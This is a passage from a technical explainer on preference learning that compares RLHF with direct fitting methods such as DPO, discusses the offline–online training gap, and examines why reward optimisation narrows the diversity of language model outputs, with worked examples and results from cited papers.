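- Both methods fit the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry likelihood.
- Every optimisation reaches its exact optimum.
- There is no reference model. In place of the KL penalty, the reinforcement learning step has an entropy bonus with a weight of 1.

Under these assumptions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. Both fits maximise the same function over the same set of rewards, so they find the same reward. That reward is $\ln \hat\pi(y)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the direct fit returns. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $e^{r}$. Here $e^{r}$ is $\hat\pi(y)$, which already sums to one, so reinforcement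 learning also returns $\hat\pi$.

The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover few answers. When several rewards fit the data equally well, the two methods have the same set of optima, but training might reach a different one with each method.

Adding a reference model turns the direct fit into DPO. The equivalence then also requires assuming that the network can represent the best of all possible policies, both with and without the reference model. The DPO optimum multiplies the plain fit's probabilities by the reference model's and rescales them, and a network that can represent both distributions might not be able to represent their product.

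Swamy and colleagues proved a similar result for demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats a human demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. With a linear loss, its expected update is identical to that of SFT. The rejected answers contribute only the average gradient of the log-probability over the model's own answers, which is zero because a policy's probabilities sum to one however the parameters change. The theorem requires no assumptions about $\Pi$ or $\mathcal{R}$.

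A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it, and sampling from the policy can't add any. By this argument too, training a policy through a reward model can at best match fitting the policy directly to the comparisons.

### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

People's actions can also be the data for a reward model. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, and applied it to the routes that taxi drivers take. The method assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often:

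$$P(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

It then picks the reward that gives the demonstrations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the highest likelihood:

$$\max_r \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(y_i) - \ln \sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}$$

The first term rises with the reward of what people did. The second penalises high rewards for anything they could have done, which stops the reward from growing everywhere.

Suppose three routes take 10, 12 and 14 minutes, drivers take them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, and the reward subtracts a fixed penalty for each minute. The likelihood is highest at a penalty of 0.32 per minute, which predicts shares of 55%, 29% and 15%. These differ from the observed shares, but the average journey is 11.2 minutes in both. With this method, whenever the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best fit matches the average of each feature in the demonstrations.

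If each route could have its own reward, the fit would reproduce the 60/20/20 split exactly, as maximum likelihood on the routes would. The simpler reward is somewhat less accurate, but it can be applied to a new road or to a city where nobody has recorded drivers.

If a policy is then trained on the fitted reward with an entropy bonus of weight 1, the optimal policy is the fitted distribution, so inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is an indirect form of imitation. Without the bonus, the optimal policy takes the 10-minute route every time. Both cases use the same demonstrations and fitted reward, so whether the result predicts drivers or outperforms them depends only on the final optimisation.

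### Does RLHF imitate the answers people preferred?

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF is itself a form of imitation, whose model is the distribution of preferred answers. They start from a policy of the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}/Z$ and fit it to the preferred answers by maximum likelihood. The loss for one preferred answer is

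$$-r(y_w) + \ln \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)}$$

If the reference model is uniform, this is the loss of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues then replace the reference model in the sum with a distribution that puts half its weight on each of the two answers in the comparison. The sum over all answers shrinks to two terms, and the loss becomes the usual reward model loss, $-\ln \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, plus a constant.

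The replacement changes the problem. For example, suppose there are three possible answers, with $e^{r}$ equal to 4, 2 and 1. Suppose also that the reference model gives each answer equally often, people compare every pair equally often, and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Share of preferred answers | Share under the RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 49% | 57% |
| Middle | 33% | 29% |
| Worst | 18% | 14% |

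Imitating the preferred answers leads to the left column and RLHF leads to the right, even with unlimited data. Each answer appears in only two thirds of the comparisons, so even an answer that won every time would make up only 67% of the preferred answers.

An uneven reference model makes the difference larger. In the example with answers A and B, suppose people always see one of each and 70% prefer A. Then 70% of the preferred answers are A, regardless of the reference model. But if the reference model gives A 10% of the time, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ gives A 21% of the time.

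Xiao and colleagues argue that SFT on the preferred answers and RLHF should in theory reach the same policy, and that they differ in practice because data and computation are limited. The table contradicts this, but their derivation supports the narrower claim that fitting a reward model imitates a person's choice between the two answers shown.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the alternative by continuing to train an SFT model on only the preferred summaries of Reddit posts, which did not improve it significantly. DPO also used the rejected summaries, and its output beat human-written summaries 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO. Xiao and colleagues' own method also learns from rejected answers, although its stated target is the distribution of preferred ones.

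### Likelihood of verdicts and likelihood of answers

The equivalence between RLHF and direct fitting applies to how well a policy predicts people's verdicts. A policy can predict those verdicts well and still be very bad at predicting what people write.

In the tablecloth example, 60 of 100 people recommend salt, but 70 of them prefer the detergent answer when they see both. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. The DPO optimum then makes detergent about 4,800 times as likely as salt. DPO predicts verdicts by multiplying the log of that ratio, 8.47, by $\beta$, which gives 0.847, the log-odds of a 70% preference for detergent. The policy therefore matches the verdicts exactly but almost never recommends salt. The log-likelihood of the 100 written answers is −508 under this policy, compared with −67.3 under one that recommends salt 60% of the time.

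The DPO loss also doesn't depend on the total probability of the answers that people compared, because it contains only ratios of their probabilities. One could divide the probabilities of salt and detergent by 1,000 and give the freed probability to a third answer, such as throwing the tablecloth away. If no comparison includes that answer, the loss stays the same. In RLHF with a separate reward model, the KL penalty works against such a change, because the policy would keep producing the third answer during training and be penalised for departing from the reference model. An excessively high reward for that answer could still outweigh the penalty.

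Developers often want to predict people's verdicts on answers rather than the answers people would give. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A user wouldn't want a model to state it as fact half the time.

### The summarisation experiments

Direct fitting is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, so developers should prefer it if the two have the same optimum. But several research groups have found that training on a fixed set of comparisons (offline training) gives worse models than training on answers that the policy produces during training (online training). Swamy and colleagues designed experiments to find out why.

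The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts. For the offline version, they trained an SFT model with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a global reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst summaries for each post. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings, so only the data differed. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts.

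Starting from the SFT model, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's at every number of human comparisons the researchers tried. A round of online training also improved a finished DPO policy without any new human data, and it did better than a second pass of offline DPO over the same comparisons. The online round also improved the policy's score on the combined objective of likelihood and closeness to the reference model. That score doesn't involve GPT-4o, the judge, so the judge wasn't the cause of the improvement.

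Swamy and colleagues object to the common explanation that a model learns more from feedback on its own answers, because the feedback here comes from a reward model trained only on the original comparisons. They accept that offline methods can fail to stay close to the reference model when the comparisons cover too few answers, but this can't account for the whole gap because both versions used the same regulariser.

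Extra samples might instead make the optimisation easier, even when the existing data already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers added posts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data but barely changed the win rate.

Perhaps reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so to test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset of only the SFT model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. On this dataset, online training from the SFT model did about as well as offline DPO. Online training still improved the DPO policy, which this explanation doesn't predict.

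The last existing explanation was that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers, and the evidence for it was more favourable. Swamy and colleagues compared global reward models, local ones, and the implicit rewards of DPO policies. They tested each kind on held-out comparisons and used it to pick the best of several summaries from a policy. The global models did best on both tests and the DPO rewards did worst. But the global models were already better on comparisons of the kind they had trained on, so generalisation to unfamiliar answers couldn't be the root cause.

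### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues propose that learning to judge writing well is simpler than learning to write well. They illustrate this with a maze. Someone judging a finished path only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while someone producing a path has to know which way to turn at every junction.

The same problem arises at each token in a language model. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose the first word before the rest is written. The right probability for that word depends on the reward of every answer that could follow, the probability of each under the reference model, and $\beta$. Suppose every answer that begins with "Soak" has a reward of 1. When an answer begins with "Sprinkle", the reference model gives it a reward of 2 a tenth of the time and a reward of 0 otherwise. The value of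 a first word is $\beta \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, where the average is over the reference model's continuations. "Soak" has a value of 1 at any $\beta$. "Sprinkle" has a value of 0.49 at $\beta = 1$, so the policy should shift towards "Soak", but a value of 1.77 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the policy should shift towards "Sprinkle". The reward model has to learn the same rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in both cases.

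This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which depends on which rewards a network can represent, not on how easily it learns them. Neural networks tend to find simple functions first. If the true reward is simple, a global reward model can learn a good approximation from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline training searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage procedure is equivalent to maximum likelihood over that smaller set, provided the policy network can represent the optimum exactly and the reward selected by this smaller search is also simple. They know of no practical way to restrict offline training to this set directly.

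If the hypothesis is right, reward models much smaller than the policy should work nearly as well as large ones, and in Swamy and colleagues' experiments they did. The advantage of online training should also disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. They tried two such tasks. In one, the summaries were two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written one. A judge would have to know the human summary to compute this score, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task. A second pass of offline DPO brought a little, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

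The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it looks. A reward model without access to the human summary can't predict the score well, and online training with a poor reward model should fail under almost any theory. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points is also ambiguous. Under the hypothesis, the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that 93,000 are far too few. But we would also expect the gap to stay the same at every data size if its cause were unrelated to the amount of data.

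### Later evidence

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the networks can't represent the functions they need to. It assumes unlimited comparisons and measures each policy by its penalised reward under people's true preferences.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
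| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; they are equal if both can represent the same rewards |

When the policy is too limited, RLHF finds the best policy available, while DPO can produce a worse one because it minimises errors in predicting human choices. When the reward model is too limited, RLHF loses information that DPO would keep. Shi and colleagues reproduced this pattern with GPT-2 Large by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so a mismatch between the two is normal in practice.

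They also compared the methods with limited data, using a simplified task with two-token answers in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this has an error on the order of $k \ln d / n$. A DPO policy's error is at least on the order of $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough, however the policy is fitted. If 10 out of 1,000 features matter, $k \ln d$ is about 69, compared with 1,000 for $d$. The two models have the same number of parameters, but the policy has to combine the reward with the reference model's predictions, and the result is complicated even when the reward is simple. This makes the argument about judging and writing precise, though only for a task built to show it.

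*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports a similar comparison on dialogue data with Pythia models. A separate, larger reward model labelled the preferences, so the researchers knew the true preferences. A reward model that started from the same SFT model as the policy predicted them more accurately than the DPO policy did. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise all of them, but the reward model could not. The equivalence theorem's main assumption, that the two networks represent the same set of rewards, therefore fails in practice, even though the networks differ only in their final layer.

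Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy offline to match both the reward model's predicted probabilities and the recorded verdicts. Its average win rate was 68.0%, against 63.3% for DPO and 72.7% for three rounds of online training. Modelling the preferences better thus closed half of the gap between DPO and online training without new samples. The other half may come from training on the policy's own answers. Online training also depends heavily on the quality of the labels. When 45% of them were flipped, its win rate fell to 11.3%, while DPO's fell to 37.6%.

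A rival explanation is that the usual offline loss is at fault. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions, and online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. They then changed the offline loss by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and ignoring tokens whose probability had changed too much. With these changes, training on the same offline data performed as well as online training. Liu and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, a psychological model of how people misjudge probabilities, but they assume that people misperceive a model's outputs in the same way as they misperceive gambles. The practical result doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does require offline data that is already fairly probable under the starting model.

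Judging isn't always easier than writing. For facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap between the two only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites an earlier test that found no gap on factual questions, and other kinds of tasks where models seemed better at producing answers than at checking them. Swamy and colleagues' explanation may therefore hold for summaries but not for questions of fact.

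### Errors that build up

An older reason to expect imitation and training on a model's own output to differ is that SFT trains a model to continue text that a person wrote, but in use the model continues its own. One odd token can lead to a context unlike any in the demonstrations, where the model is more likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell analysed this problem for behaviour cloning in 2010. Suppose a model imitates an expert for $H$ steps, earns up to 1 point per step, and disagrees with the expert at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps on the expert's own path. On average, it can score lower than the expert by an amount on the order of $\varepsilon H^2$, because it has $H$ chances to make a mistake and can lose all the remaining points when it makes one. With a mistake rate of 1 in 1,000 and no recovery, the model loses an average of 4.9 points out of 100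 over 100 steps, and 18.8 out of 200 over 200 steps. If it could recover immediately, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 points respectively.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that maximum likelihood often avoids the quadratic growth. The older analysis bounds the error at each step and multiplies by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the model departs from the expert at any point in a whole run. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the first departure happens on the expert's own path, so its probability is the same whether the expert or the model is in control. Training on log-probabilities keeps this probability low for whole runs. With $n$ demonstrations, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

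$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. At up to 1 point per step, $R = H$, and the bound grows in proportion to the length. If the total reward has a fixed maximum, length doesn't matter at all.

The result requires that the network can represent the expert and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. It also requires the expert to be predictable, which people writing text are not. For experts who vary their actions, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length when every step earns a reward. No imitation method avoids this in the worst case, even one that asks the expert what to do in situations the model has reached. If the total reward has a fixed maximum, the bound is again independent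 of length. A single grade for a whole answer has such a maximum, so compounding errors may matter less for chatbots than the older theory implies.

RLHF trains on the model's own text, so it can penalise mistakes that human demonstrations never contain. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains the advantage of online training, because a language model can't take back a token once it has written it. But it can still write a correction afterwards. Their two-word experiment doesn't show whether they are right, because cutting the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5 makes the writing easier and also leaves little room for errors to build up. The ROUGE-L experiment is better evidence because it kept the longer summaries. Online training still had no advantage, so long text alone can't produce one.

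## Why does reward optimisation narrow the range of answers?

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time, whereas a base model usually produces more variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured how each stage of the pipeline affects a model in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but produced less diverse outputs. Researchers have since traced the narrowing to the objective, the preference data and the demonstrations used before RLHF begins.

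### Matching people's preferences

A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish may need to know whether customers favour the vegan one by 90 to 10 or the meat one by 80 to 20. A model that only names the winner is not much help. With this example in mind, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, looked for an objective whose optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences:

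$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

A policy is preference matching if, for any two answers, the ratio of the probabilities it gives them equals the Bradley–Terry odds of choosing the first over the second.

The objective they considered adds a regulariser $R$, which depends on the probability the policy gives to an answer:

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) + R(\pi(y))\big]$$

As in the derivation of the reward-tilted distribution, the derivative of each term must equal the same constant $c$ at the maximum:

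$$r(y) + \frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = c$$

For a preference matching policy, $r(y)$ equals $\ln \pi(y)$ plus a constant. Substituting this and merging the constants gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\ln \pi + c' \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants don't affect the optimum. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every answer's score, and $C_2/\pi$ becomes $C_2$ for every answer when multiplied by the answer's probability. That leaves $-\ln \pi$, whose average is the policy's entropy. Matching preferences therefore requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, the same bonus that Swamy and colleagues needed for their equivalence theorem.

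In the same notation, the usual KL penalty is $R = -\beta \ln \pi + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. It has the right form only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives every answer the same probability, which no language model does. The derivation does not depend on errors in the reward, so a perfect reward model would not remove the mismatch. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence would not remove it either, because the reference model would still be in the formula.

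If the reference model gives one of two answers a much higher probability than the other, the trained policy may too, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. When they sampled two answers per prompt, the reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preference probabilities were much more even. They suspect that length makes the reference model's probabilities so extreme, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If a typical token has a probability of one fifth, ten extra tokens make an answer about 10 million times less likely. A 70% preference for the longer answer doesn't offset this, since it multiplies the answer's odds by 2.3 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 4,800 at $\beta = 0.1$.

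However, these odds compare two particular wordings, and people can word the same opinion in many ways. A policy could be far more likely to produce one text than another and still express the two texts' opinions equally often. Extreme odds between two texts are therefore weak evidence for Xiao and colleagues' warning that RLHF makes a model disregard minority opinions.

### Why exact matching produced unreadable text

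Preference matching also has a problem, because the sum in its target runs over every possible text. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models that Xiao and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Suppose gibberish outnumbers readable text by $10^{50}$ to one. For even half of the output to be readable, the reward for readable text would need to be higher than the reward for gibberish by $\ln 10^{50}$, or about 115. A difference of 4.6 already corresponds to a 99% preference, and fitting a reward model to readable answers does little to make it score gibberish so low.

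With the plain entropy bonus, OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, which is the inverse of a typical token's probability, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Llama-2-7B's perplexity was only 7.15, compared with 5.48 under standard RLHF. The exact optimum should be mostly gibberish for both models, so Llama probably ended training far from it. Standard RLHF avoids this problem because the reference model gives gibberish almost no probability.

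Xiao and colleagues therefore combined an entropy bonus with a KL penalty. Their conditional version applies the bonus only to answers whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and the penalty to the rest. They prove that the optimum matches preferences among the answers above the threshold.

They tested it on a public dataset with 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they sampled two answers and measured the KL divergence from the policy's relative probabilities for the pair to the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. The table shows the result for the best threshold in each setting. In both methods, $\beta$ divides the reward.

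| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Conditional preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The divergence falls by at most 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, and it remains large. If the reward model assigned equal probability to two answers and the policy always gave the same one, the divergence would be 0.69, about the same as OPT's best result. A policy would have a divergence of 1.57 if it always gave an answer that the reward model predicts people would choose 21% of the time.

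The new method didn't make the text more varied either, although it brought the trained models closer to the reward model's odds. In the Llama test at $\beta = 1$, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254.

### Exponential ratios

Developers often set $\beta$ far below 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* examines the exact optimum at such settings. The odds between two answers are the reference model's odds times $e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$, so they grow exponentially with the difference in reward. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and $\beta = 0.001$, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, times as likely. The other answer still has some probability, but too little for it ever to appear in practice.

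When two answers earn equal rewards, any imbalance between them in the reference model remains, as with the two synonyms earlier. Equal rewards are common in checkable problems, where every correct solution earns a reward of 1. An unusual correct proof therefore stays as rare relative to the standard one as it was in the reference model.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which answer is more likely after optimisation. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a better answer has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$, and the better answer is more likely only when $\beta$ is smaller than this. Both answers are common only in a narrow range of $\beta$.

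A forward KL penalty looks like a natural remedy, because forward KL becomes infinite if the policy drops an answer that the reference model gives. The optimum then has a different formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their ratio from the reference model, and a small $\beta$ again favours the best answer. The forward penalty slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one is preferred 70% of the time, the less popular answer keeps a share of 5.6% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.06% at $\beta = 0.001$, compared with 0.02% and practically zero under the usual penalty.

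It also doesn't turn reinforcement learning into maximum likelihood, because it measures divergence from the reference model rather than from the data. Minimising forward KL to the reward-tilted distribution would require fine-tuning on samples from that distribution. Some methods approximate this by generating many answers, keeping those with the highest rewards and fine-tuning on them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that changing the divergence can still do a lot to preserve variety in reasoning models. They start from the finding that training on checkable rewards often improves a model's first attempt but makes it less likely to solve a problem when given many attempts. Their argument need not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, because a solution with a 5.6% share turns up about once in 18 attempts, which is useful to someone who can check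 every attempt, while one with a 0.02% share turns up about once in 5,000.

### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy changes the reward and keeps the penalty. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) sets a threshold for a good answer and finds $z$, the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. Every good answer $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

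In the reward-tilted distribution, every good answer $y$ has the same weight, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$, so the optimum makes all good answers equally likely. If two synonyms are equally good but the reference model uses one of them 90% of the time, the rarer one gets a reward bonus of $0.1 \ln 9 \approx 0.22$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for each valid answer. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually the 1 that the base model favoured. The exact optimum would have kept the base model's mixture of 1s and 2s, so the training process must have added to the narrowing. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still earned nearly the full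 reward.

The results on chat were more mixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' requests and measured the answers in several ways.

| | Untrained model | Ordinary training (RLOO) | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a separate reward model | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.193 |

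MARA raised the score and the number of distinct kinds of answer, although the increase from 3.88 to 4.14 is within the margin of error. Semantic diversity, a measure of how far apart the answers are in meaning, did not recover. This may be because MARA equalises the probabilities of texts, and ten paraphrases of one idea count as ten texts. In drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules, MARA found about 4% more distinct molecules above the lower of two quality thresholds, but their structures were not clearly more varied.

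*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the practice of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty can only oppose. The proposed fix is to divide each answer's reward by the policy's current probability of giving it, so that rare answers count for more. If that divisor stays fixed during each update, the update follows the gradient of

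$$\sum_y r(y) \ln \pi(y)$$

This is the maximum likelihood objective, with rewards in place of the frequencies of people's answers. When rewards are positive and there is no KL penalty, the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. An answer with twice the reward is therefore twice as likely, rather than exponentially more likely.

### A preference for familiar text

All of these remedies assume that the reward is worth matching or maximising. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look for a cause in the preference data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust statements that are easy to process. Raters might therefore prefer typical text even when it is no better. The researchers model the reward as

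$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\epsilon$ is noise and $\alpha$ is the strength of what they call typicality bias. A base model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is.

They estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure typicality, and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 0.57 means that people choose an answer about 64% of the time if its average log-probability per token is 1 higher than the other answer's.

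Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, typicality bias raises the reference model's probability ratios to the power $\gamma$, which acts like sampling at a lower temperature. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7, so if the reference model gives two equally useful answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, the odds between them rise from 9 to one to more than 2 million to one.

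That calculation probably exaggerates the effect for long answers. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the per-token average, the exponent for a 200-token answer is $1 + 0.57/(200 \times 0.1)$, or only about 1.03. The more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, so raters may prefer it partly for that reason. The data support a preference for familiar text, but they don't show that this preference causes most of the narrowing.

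Preference matching would not remove this bias, because it reproduces the reward model's preferences, including any preference for familiar text. Zhang and colleagues instead change the prompt. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with a direct request. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, the plain request achieved 93% coverage, against 87% for a version that also asked for probabilities.

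### When does a model lose its variety?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models, through each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think models learn to reason before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

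| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came from SFT, the maximum likelihood stage. This fits the theory, because maximum likelihood preserves the diversity of its training data, and the Think models' demonstrations came from only two other AI models. The Instruct models started from the Think SFT model and then trained on data from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO, which trains on preferences, had a larger effect on the Instruct models because they still had more diversity to lose.

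The RL-Zero result doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of narrowing, because those models learned from checkable rewards, not people's preferences. But it does show that training can stop far from the theoretical optimum. Without a KL penalty, the optimal model would always give the single best answer, yet the Think models' final stage had no such penalty and slightly increased their diversity.

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. The loss does not always show in vocabulary. In story writing, the Think models used more varied wording than the base model, but their stories were much more alike in meaning.

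In July 2026, Jang, Kim and Lee tested variety more directly by asking models to behave randomly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, they told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to reach the target. Over five such tasks, the error averaged 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing.

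Raising the temperature couldn't fix this. On some tasks the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by 14 or more. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2. GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of calls when told not to pick 42.

Jang and colleagues then compared base models with their post-trained versions. In the OLMo-2 family, the sampling error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose developer describes its post-training as SFT without RLHF. More training on ordinary text and code did not cause a similar rise. RLHF therefore can't be the only cause, and the base models were already poor at some of the tasks. Anyone who simulates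 many survey respondents by calling a model repeatedly may get one respondent's answer many times over.

### Is narrowing a fault?

*Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, treats the narrowing as damage. Outputs start to sound the same, and some models keep rhyming when a user wants unrhymed verse. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that people who repeatedly read similar outputs may come to think alike. But narrower models can also be better by readers' standards. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although 16 stories contained the equivalent of only 2.6 different ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The Think and Instruct models are therefore a good choice for someone who wants one story, but not for someone who wants sixteen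 different ones.

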